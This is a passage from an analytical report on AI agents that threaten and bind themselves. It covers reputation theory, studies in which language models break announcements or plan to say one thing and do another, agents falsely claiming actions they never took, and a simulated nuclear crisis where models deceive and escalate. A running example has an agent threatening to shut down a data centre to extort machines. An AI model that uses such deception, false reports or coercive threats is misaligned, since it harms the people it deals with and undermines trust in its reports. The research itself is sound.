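A's advantage over B comes entirely from what each side believed before they met, and nothing A says adds to it. B may have read test results for A's model, heard of earlier incidents or learned something about how A's developer trains agents. If independent testers found that one developer's agents stuck to a refused demand until the end in 10% of trials, and another's in 1%, the first developer's agents would usually win disputes with the second's, even though the large majority of them don't have this flaw.

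The reasoning of Kreps and Wilson and of Abreu and Gul suggests what would change if agents could be copied, though neither pair wrote about that case. A thousand copies of one model in a thousand data centres resemble a chain with a thousand shops. Suppose a target thinks each copy has a 15% chance of being bound. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that either all the copies are bound or none are, and that otherwise they are independent. If one copy backs down after its threat is refused, the target's estimate for every other copy falls from 15% to 1.5%, and the target will resist them all. If the agents had been trained separately and had nothing in common, the estimate for the others would have stayed at 15%.

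A shared reputation can grow just as suddenly. If one copy shuts its site down, and the target believes that only a bound agent would do this, the target's estimate that the other copies are bound jumps to 91.5%. Anyone who controlled all the copies would be tempted to sacrifice one site and collect from the rest. Targets that foresaw this would treat the shutdown as weaker evidence, just as competitors treat a chain store's decision to fight as weaker evidence when an ordinary chain might also fight.

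The copies may not cooperate in this. If each works for a different company, the company whose site goes offline gets nothing from the concessions that others win later. Kreps and Wilson describe a comparable case in which the competitors are all of the same kind but each plays only once. The first nearly always reveals the truth about the group, because it has little reason to pretend for later ones. Copies that serve different customers might likewise reveal a shared bluff at the first real refusal. They would also gain nothing from a reputation if all the deadlines fell on the same night, since no target would see how the others had fared.

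Kreps and Wilson concede that they made reputation easy to destroy, and they think this fragility is part of what makes it powerful. An ordinary chain store fights hard because one lapse would ruin its reputation. A lapse by any copy of an AI agent would ruin the reputation of all the copies, and the developer cannot watch every negotiation. But copies with the same weights can receive different instructions, so if one is caught giving way, its owner might claim that only that copy had orders to do so. The target's 90% estimate that the copies are alike matters so much because it determines how far this excuse can succeed.

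Some agents might be able to avoid acquiring a reputation. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider AI agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned, for example by running on trusted hardware that enforces the deletion. They suggest that an agent that credibly forgets past offers cannot sustain threats based on reputation, which could make bargaining more efficient. The hardware matters because a program could otherwise keep a hidden copy of its memory. Forgetting would do less against a series of targets that hear about each other's shutdowns, because the claimant's reputation is then in the targets' memories.

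### Whether an agent would want to be thought badly built

If others give way to agents that may be defective, a developer might prefer its agents to have a bad reputation. The table shows that this incentive is uneven. When A's prior is 10%, B gains nothing by raising its own from 1% to 10%, which only removes A's advantage and lengthens the delay. B gains only if people think it more likely to be bound than A. At 20%, B's average rises to 0.50, and A then has the same reason to overtake B. If both kept raising their priors until they reached 50%, they would waste about a third of the value they were dividing, and unbound agents on both sides would still average only 0.40.

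The agent that others most suspect of being bound has the most to lose from an inspection showing that it is not. If B, the weaker side, proved that it is not bound, it would give in at once every time and still get 0.40, and A would no longer have to wait. If A proved the same about itself while B stayed at 1%, A's average would fall from 0.58 to 0.40.

A bad reputation also has drawbacks that Abreu and Gul's model leaves out. Their bound agents always stop once they get what they asked for, but a badly built agent might not. If 15% of agents shut the data centre down after a refusal, but 6% do so even after the target complies, yielding reduces the risk by only nine percentage points, less than the ten that would justify handing over the machines. Customers and trading partners would also have good reason to avoid such an agent. A developer would therefore want its agents to seem stubborn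 in disputes but sound in every other way, and it is hard to create both impressions of a single set of weights that others can judge only from the outside.

### Which bound agents to assume

Kreps and Wilson themselves raised the main objection to these models. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the small initial uncertainty. If so, the result depends on which kinds of bound agent the theorist allows. The theorist has to choose those kinds, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". In a model with agents bound to demand 0.6, unbound agents bluff by demanding 0.6. If the model had agents bound to share equally, unbound agents would imitate those too.

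Abreu and Gul reply by allowing many kinds of bound agent at once and letting the unbound ones choose which to imitate. Imitating a given kind then becomes less rewarding as more agents do it. Suppose 5% of agents are bound to demand 0.6 and another 5% to demand 0.8, and all the unbound agents ask for 0.6. An agent that asked for 0.8 would then certainly be bound, and an unbound opponent would give in to it immediately. Some unbound agents would therefore switch to 0.8, making that demand less convincing, until all the demands they imitated were equally rewarding.

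Abreu and Gul find that, with enough kinds of bound agent, delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience as binding becomes very rare on both sides at comparable rates. Two equally patient agents each get about half, however common each kind of bound agent is relative to the others. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) extends the reply to players who continue to affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate. Ordinary theory does not predict how these players will split the gains, but adding a rich set of bound types gives a specific prediction. Allowing more types can thus narrow the range of outcomes, contrary to what the objection might suggest.

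But bound agents must be extremely rare before a smaller demand makes up for being less likely to be bound. Suppose A still demands 0.6 and remains ten times as likely as B to be bound to its demand. B tries to escape its weak position by demanding only 0.5. If the priors are 10% for A and 1% for B, this hardly helps, and B still gives in at once 82% of the time. If they are one in 100,000 and one in a million, the advantage passes to B, and A gives in at once 37% of the time. A gives in at once 90% of the time only when the priors fall to one in a billion and one in ten billion.

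If faults in training leave one AI agent in a hundred unable to back down, the reassuring result about equal shares is therefore a poor guide, and it matters which demands the faulty agents make. A few developers supply many of the agents in use, so there may be only a few kinds of fault. Testers can partly measure these faults, as they could not with a chain store, by running a model through thousands of refusals and recording how often it persists and with what demands.

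They would also have to find out how rigid the persistent agents are. Abreu and Gul describe a bound agent that demands a certain share but would accept anything above 80% of it. An opponent could test the agent with an offer just above that level. A bound agent would accept it, while an unbound one might reject it, revealing that it is unbound, and still get more. Conceding is then no longer the only way to reveal that one is unbound, and details such as who makes offers and how often can again affect the result.

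## Language models that announce an action and then choose

Three studies from 2026 measured how reliably language models keep their word when nothing enforces it. This is simpler to measure than how often a model persists with a demand, which running it through thousands of refusals would show. In two of the studies, models announced an action and then chose in private whether to take it. In the third, users asked models to do things they often had no means of doing.

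### Breaking an announcement that someone else wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six standard games for groups of three, four or five. Each model read the rules, an announcement that it had supposedly made, and the announcements of the other players. It then chose its action in private. The researchers invented the other players and wrote all the announcements so that they could test every combination. They asked for each decision five times and used the most common answer. They prompted the model to maximise its payout and set no penalty for departing from its announcement.

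One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives the person who orders it 10 in enjoyment and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. With three diners, the model's payoffs are as follows.

| | Both others order cheap | One other orders expensive | Both others order expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model orders cheap | 3 | 1 | −1 |
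| Model orders expensive | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ordering the expensive dish always raises a model's own payout by 3, although everyone does better if all order cheap (3 each) than if all order expensive (2 each). A model that only maximizes its own payout will therefore order expensive whatever it has announced. Since the researchers assigned "cheap" as the announcement in half of the cases, such a model breaks exactly half of its announcements. GPT-5 did this in groups of every size. In groups of three, DeepSeek-v3.2 also broke half of its announcements, but because it always ordered cheap, whatever it had announced.

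Across all the games, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In some games, many of these departures result from how the researchers assigned the announcements. In the Public Goods game, for instance, a player announces a contribution of 0 to 5 tokens and earns most by contributing nothing, so a model that ignores its announcement breaks it about five times in six. GPT-5 broke its announcements at about that rate, 83% of the time.

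The table gives each model's overall rate. The last column shows how often the reasoning behind a broken announcement did not mention the announcement. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge this.

| Model | Announcements broken | Broken without any mention of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 42% |
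| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 59% |

Qwen3-30B looks the most honest, but it may have just been bad at the games. In one game, it took the action it had announced in more than 90% of the cases where switching would have earned more without hurting anyone.

In half of the 20,428 cases where a model broke its announcement, it ignored the announcement in its reasoning. In another 30%, it acknowledged a change in neutral terms. In only about 16%, the model mentioned lying or betrayal, or considered the strategic side of the announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than deliberate deception. They caution that written reasoning can leave out what drove the choice. In one of their own examples, Qwen3-30B argued for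 keeping its promise to catch no fish and then caught five.

Some of the broken promises were also harmless or even helpful. In the fishing game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. If the model has announced that it will catch two fish and the others have announced four each, keeping its word destroys the lake and leaves everyone with nothing, while catching one fish instead saves the lake.

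The cases most informative about threats are those where keeping the announcement lowers the model's payoff, because a claimant that meets a refusal would also lose by carrying out its threat. In the Diner's Dilemma, models that had supposedly announced the cheap dish ordered the expensive one about three times in four. The remaining quarter includes models like DeepSeek-v3.2 that would have ordered the cheap dish anyway, so not all of it reflects good faith.

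Assigning the announcements makes the comparison between models fair but limits what it shows. A model that reads "You publicly announced: cheap" did not choose those words and had no chance to influence anyone with them. It may treat the sentence as one more fact about the game. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned commitments would probably break their own as well. That is plausible, but a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep.

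### Plans to announce one thing and do another

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then announced in turn, read the others' announcements, and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings carried over to the next round.

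This design distinguishes agents that planned to break their word from agents that changed their minds. The table covers groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. It gives the percentage of announcements the agents broke and, in brackets, the percentage of those breaks that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
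| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97 (over 99) | 27 (98) | 98 (over 99) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Waiting for someone else to volunteer | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Paying into a shared pool | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Working on a project where the lowest effort counts | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

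Where agents broke their word most often, they had planned nearly all of the breaks. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in one game but broke most of those it made in two others. A target that knew a claimant's record in one kind of dealing would therefore know little about whether the claimant would keep its word in another.

The plans are weaker evidence of intent than they may appear. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also note that a plan the model writes may not reflect the process that produced its action, so they call the premeditation self-reported.

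A high rate of broken announcements does not always mean exploitation, either. In the bill-splitting game, agents running on GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 each. Agents running on Llama announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each. If listeners know that a speaker's announcements are false 98% of the time, they can predict its choices nearly as well as if the announcements were true 98% of the time.

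Repeated play made some announcements more truthful but did not make the agents more cooperative. In the restaurant game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, though the rate later rose as high as 28%. Mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents at first mostly announced the cheap option and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive option and still ordering it. Their trust in each other rose, but they still earned 2 each.

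### When sender and receiver disagree about what a claim means

Groups that combined Llama with another model had much less equal outcomes. With five diners, an agent that orders the cheap meal while the other four order the expensive one gets −1.8, and the others get 3.2 each. A Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. These averages are consistent with the Llama agent ordering the cheap meal in about three of the ten rounds with GPT and about half the rounds with Claude, while the others kept ordering the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. It was wider when the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else.

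Shi and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that Llama treats another agent's announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. Some of their data fit this explanation poorly. Llama agents gave the GPT agents trust ratings below 2 out of 5. In all-Llama groups, they broke nearly all their announcements and almost always ordered the cheap option, so the lone Llama agent may partly have been following a habit that others could exploit. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT agents also earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did. The experiments show that mixing models can produce lasting winners and losers, but the evidence that announcements are the cause is weaker.

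If models do differ in this way, an unverified threat can cause avoidable losses even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose the claimant in the data centre comes from a developer whose agents say "I am bound" as an opening position, and only 3% of them are. A target that takes the sentence literally hands over machines worth 10 to avoid an average loss of 3. Now suppose another developer's agents say it only after seriously trying to bind themselves, and 30% of them succeed. A target that dismisses all such statements loses 30 on average by resisting, when it could have lost 10 by yielding. The bound claimants also lose 50 each time they carry out the threat.

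In the threat game, each side knows how the other uses its messages. Two agents from different developers may not share this understanding, and ten rounds of feedback were not enough to close the gap between Llama and the others in the restaurant game. A target with a midnight deadline gets only one round. The agents might also mean different things by "bound". One could use the word for a strong intention or an instruction from its operator, and another for a change it cannot reverse.

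### Sincere claims that are false

An agent may also be wrong about itself. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise of later action empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the system it runs on can carry it out. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler may answer "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it will not run again until the user writes to it, so it has no means of keeping the promise. Tang, Shen and colleagues also count two related failures, in which an agent reports an action it never took, or promises an action it has the right tool for and never uses the tool.

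The benchmark has 293 requests for things such as reminders, later deliveries and remembering a preference for next time. The agent answers them in five setups. One has no tools, and another has basic tools such as a calculator. The other three each add one ability to the basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing work to human staff. Tang and colleagues tested four fairly small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI.

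| | Four open models | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with no tools | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| Failures with no tools after the prompt explains what the agent cannot do | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Failures with a scheduler | 14.8% | 3% |

Without tools, the open models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. In 8.7% of their replies, the models claimed to have done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such claim in 5,860 replies across all conditions. It usually explained what it could not do or told users how to do it themselves.

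GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every reply, including its own, and ran at different settings from the open models. Human annotators found that it labelled some acceptable replies as failures. Even after removing all the disputed cases, Tang and colleagues estimate that the open models failed at least 31.5% of the time. They wrote over half of the requests from templates, and every request invites a promise. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the open models failed 26.2% of the time without tools.

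Replies to the requests about memory come closest to a claim of self-binding, because "I'll remember that next time" is a statement about the agent's own future state. Without tools, the open models failed on 82% of these requests. Even with a working memory tool, agents falsely said they had saved something in about one in ten replies to the whole set of requests. An agent that says "I have rewritten my weights" could be making the same kind of mistake. It may have no access to its weights, or it may have access but never have started the training run.

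Tang and colleagues judge a promise by the agent's setup and do not measure the agent's sincerity. But their definition allows for a claimant that sincerely but wrongly says it is bound. If the target resists, the claimed binding has no effect, as with a bluffer. A test for deception would not expose this claimant, so a target that could confirm its honesty would still need to know how often honest claims of this kind are true. If only one sincere claim in 20 is backed by a working binding, *q* is 5% and the target should resist.

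The target may be able to rule out some bindings without reading any weights. If the operator's records show that the claimant can send messages but cannot start a training run or schedule a shutdown, then a claim that it has done either is false. Access to the necessary tools does not confirm such a claim, because the agent may not have used them.

A mistaken promise can be more dangerous than a mistaken threat. Suppose the claimant really has scheduled the shutdown and offers to cancel it once the target hands over the machines. If the claimant runs only when someone writes to it, and the target hands over the machines without sending a message, the claimant won't run to cancel the shutdown. The site will go down even though the target complied.

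A false belief might also have some of the same effect as a binding. An agent convinced that it could no longer back down might not look for a way to do so, and might carry out the threat even though it could still stop.

### Promises compared with threats

None of the three studies gave a model a real way to bind itself in a conflict. In both sets of games, the rules did not hold models to their announcements. The scheduler in *Empty Commitments* comes a little closer, because a reminder goes off later without the agent deciding again. Open models given this tool used it in 54.8% of their replies, but they did so to help a user and had no reason to make the reminder hard to cancel.

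The promise-breaking results come from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models of similar age or older, so they may not describe later models. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the three studies, appears only in the study of empty commitments. Its low failure rate there does not show whether it keeps its promises, because a model that seldom promises the impossible may still break promises it could keep.

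The studies also tested promises and plain announcements, not threats. Each player in the games said what it would do, and then all of them acted at once. No player refused a demand and then waited to see whether the other side would carry out a punishment that hurt them both. Models may break threats more often than promises, since many developers train them to avoid causing harm, or less often, for instance if their instructions tell them to show resolve. How often a model orders the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one doesn't show which is more likely.

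## Threats between language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, who could threaten each other, carry out the threats or give way. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of the threats, and no player made a concession in any of the 21 games. An agent that binds itself to a threat relies on its target to yield, so these results are some evidence against binding. The evidence is limited because the rules and prompts gave the players little reason to yield, and none of them could bind itself.

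### How the game worked

Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. One state had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared surprise attack.

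On each turn, a player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, wrote a public signal and chose a private action. The signal announced what the player would do that turn and could add a conditional threat. The action did not have to match the signal.

The players chose from 30 actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a score that the players could not see. Returning to the starting positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and attacking them 1,000. Eight actions scored below zero, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender.

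Both sides moved at the same time. The side whose action scored higher gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. A player saw the opponent's signal only on the next turn, along with the opponent's action. A signal therefore could not deceive anyone about the move it described, but it became part of the record that opponents used to forecast later moves. A conditional threat could still affect what the opponent did next.

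Under these rules, a threat could also win territory without persuading the opponent. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was close to defeat on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy cities while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat, and the difference in scores was enough to win the game. The losing copy did not yield, and it had not seen the threat when it moved.

### Signals and actions

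Payne found that the models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall. The table gives each model's rate and how often its opponents rated it highly credible.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less aggressive | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
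| Rated highly credible on its signals | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rated highly credible on its resolve | 46% | 51% | 26% |

Claude's consistency varied with the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when they scored below 200. It went further than it had announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. On turn 40 of one game, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the opponent's cities.

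Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust to exploit it later. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study, he quotes Claude's reasoning that its opponent expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception". The format may have helped them grasp it, since every turn required a signal and an action that could differ.

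Claude's consistency also changed partly because of the scoring. Payne counted an action as a match if it scored within 50 points of the signal. Conventional actions are about 10 points apart, so announcing limited sanctions and then launching air strikes counted as a match. Most nuclear actions are 75 to 150 points apart, so going even one step beyond the signal usually counted as a mismatch.

Payne concludes that Claude would do at least what it signalled. His breakdown can't establish this because it sorts turns by Claude's action, not its signal. If Claude signalled a nuclear strike and then made a conventional attack, the turn would appear in the low-stakes group, where Claude fell short of its signal 13% of the time. The breakdown therefore doesn't show how often Claude carried out its nuclear threats, which is what a threatened opponent needs to know.

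### How a record of restraint misled opponents

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its actions averaged a score of 78, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Opponents trusted it to hold back, so they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, its average score rose to 200 and it won six of eight. Against Claude, it went from three losses without a deadline to three wins with one.

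In a game with a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but made only a conventional assault. Gemini noted "a consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and forecast all-out conventional war for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into an attack on cities, and the game ended.

Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its own reputation, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. On turn 19 its choice matched its signal exactly, and Gemini was misled because it could not yet see the signal. GPT-5.2's reasoning for that turn was about the approaching deadline and its losing position on "the only victory metric (territory)". That looks more like a response to the end of the game than a plan prepared over the previous 18 turns.

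Whatever GPT-5.2 intended, its earlier record was a poor guide to what it would do once a defeat could no longer be reversed. In formal models of reputation, ordinary players act tough so that others will think they are bound. GPT-5.2 had instead acquired a reputation for backing down, which misled its opponents. Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game that it was winning. It wrote that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but still forecast no more than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Likewise, a target in the data centre that had only seen the claimant back down when there was time to spare would know little about what the claimant would do at midnight.

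The deadlines may not fully explain the change, because some of the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, players were told that losing meant the end of their government, and in another, that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure mattered.

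### How often threats worked

Payne measured the response to threats in several ways.

| What a player did | Number of cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took any nuclear-level action, including a signal or threat | 268 | 25% |
| Chose a nuclear strike or something higher on the scale | 28 | 14% |

The last figure comes from an appendix, and the main text gives 18% for the same threshold. By either figure, opponents seldom eased off after the most extreme actions. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

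The figures for conditional threats are harder to interpret. The remaining 73% combine opponents that escalated with opponents that carried on as before. If a player threatens to use nuclear weapons if its opponent does, and the opponent keeps fighting without them, the threat may have worked, but Payne would count it as a failure. Payne would count a threat as a success if the opponent eased its attacks but gave up none of the land it had taken. The method therefore probably makes deterrence look less effective than it was and coercion more effective. Some opponents would also have eased off without any threat, so the 27% does not measure the threats' effect.

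GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably, but opponents eased off after only 29% of its threats, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2's. Claude made too few threats to rule out a moderate advantage. Payne says the few threats that deterred opponents came from players that had already shown they would act.

The scoring also meant that, until someone had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne included this rule to reflect the idea that a state must show it is willing to act before others take its gravest threats seriously. Untested threats therefore failed to win games partly because of how he designed the scoring.

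### When both sides believed each other

Payne argues that each side's belief in the other's threats sped up conflict rather than making the crisis more stable. His evidence comes from games that models played against themselves.

| Game | Credibility of both players | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
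| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

In the game between two copies of Claude, each expected the other to keep escalating. On turn 5, one of them reasoned that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked, and it chose a large nuclear campaign. This was sensible under the rules, because a player that holds back while its opponent escalates loses territory. The more a player believes its opponent will escalate, the stronger its reason to escalate too.

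But the GPT-5.2 game, where credibility was also high, ran for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each copy trusted the other to show restraint. Gemini's copies trusted each other least and took nuclear-level action soonest. Each model played only one game, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios, so the table doesn't show that credibility generally speeds up conflict. It is more consistent with the idea that players act on forecasts they trust, so the result depends on what they expect. Two agents that each believed the other was bound to escalate might behave like the two Claudes.

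### Why nobody gave way

In about 650 choices, no model took any of the eight conciliatory actions, not even the symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Losing models sometimes fought less hard, but they never offered a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

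His prompts encouraged the second view. In the alliance scenario, players read that appearing weak would set off a cascade of defections. In the regime scenario, defeat meant "the complete destruction of your political system". If complying is as bad as nuclear war, the target's threshold for yielding is 100%, so it should resist any threat that might be empty.

The rules also discouraged backing down. A player hit by a nuclear attack lost forces and could lose territory, but deaths did not count towards the result. Conceding usually meant losing ground at once. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne set up the game so that aggression was correlated with winning. In Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggests instead that models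 "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Under either explanation, the players had little to fear from a threat, and binding the other side to carry it out would not make the consequences more frightening.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to what models read in training. The best-known works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written on how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie also warn that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. That limits what the study can contribute to nuclear strategy, but it matters less for this report, which is about AI agents.

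The roles may also have shaped the models' style. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", but the briefing had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and the differences between the models persisted.

### Accidents that looked like decisions

Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only that player learned that the replacement was an accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Jacobs misreports them as choices the models made against their own reasoning.

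Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen the tactical strikes described above. In the other, it had chosen a final warning, and the simulation carried out the attack it had only meant to threaten. Gemini made the third attack deliberately, in the scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The LessWrong critique objects that Payne's totals include the accidents and that he cites these two attacks as evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. It adds that no model took actions at the level of a nuclear strike or above more than 11% of the time, although 95% of games included at least one such strike.

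The accidents also affected players' reputations, because opponents saw an accidental escalation as a departure from what the player had announced, and no player ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. If an AI agent's threat were carried out by accident, others might similarly conclude that the agent had been bound to carry it out, and give in to its next demand because of that mistake.

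### Whether other simulations agree

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Payne's game, but it gave a different result. It describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. The players avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only in a third version, which gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that a game's objectives may explain escalation better than the character of the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't say which difference between the games was responsible.

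In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay says that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave a model historical cases and military doctrine and ran more specific scenarios hundreds of times. Nuclear use tended to begin when a side was about to lose a conventional war, much as GPT-5.2 escalated when it was about to lose a game. But nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. So targets in his simulations seem to have been more willing to stop than in Payne's, if not to surrender.

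Newer models also respond strongly to how a prompt presents the situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute over Greenland. They escalated in 10.7% of rounds with the original prompt and in 28.6% when the prompt emphasised coercion, and every model escalated more often. When the prompt invoked fundamental norms of international law, the rate was 10.9%. An agent's owner could therefore change how it responds to threats by changing its prompt and leaving its weights alone.

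Payne played most combinations of models and scenario only once, and identical prompts can produce different decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of its questions to eight models five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. These were single decisions with no opponent responding, so the results don't contradict Payne's, but the inconsistent answers suggest that rerunning his 21 games could produce different winners. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and that newer models may behave differently from those he tested.

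### Threats without binding

The language models in Payne's simulation could announce a threat and then ignore it on the next turn. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more effective, but Payne's models had nothing like them. His results therefore describe how models respond to opponents that can still abandon their threats.

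If targets responded to a bound claimant in the same way, it would lose heavily. Even if every opponent that eased off is counted as having fully yielded, which is generous, targets yielded 27% of the time. At that rate, with the stakes from the data centre example, a claimant that is free to back down gains 2.7 on average, while a bound claimant loses about 34. A bound claimant would need its target to yield five times in six to break even.

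A binding commitment could make threats succeed more often only where targets resist because they doubt the threat, as some of the models in Payne's simulation did. Before GPT-5.2's strike on turn 19, Gemini wrote that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing". Proof that GPT-5.2 could not back down might have changed Gemini's forecast, but a claim to be bound would probably have looked like another bluff. The copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and escalated anyway, so for them even proof might have made matters worse.

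An experiment could separate these cases by letting one player give up its later choices and varying whether the opponent can verify that it has done so. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with the same model and scenario, varying the players' goals and the form of their moves. The same design could add a binding commitment, with penalties for destruction large enough that a target could gain by yielding.

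## Racing to bind first and striking before a rival binds

When both agents in a dispute can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so first. If one is visibly bound to carry out a threat, the other can only give way or bring on a disaster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could push advanced AI systems into binding themselves too early and coming into conflict.

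His argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it worries enough about its reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first gets its way, so each wants to commit before learning much about the other or thinking hard about what to commit to. If both commit in ignorance of each other, they may lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

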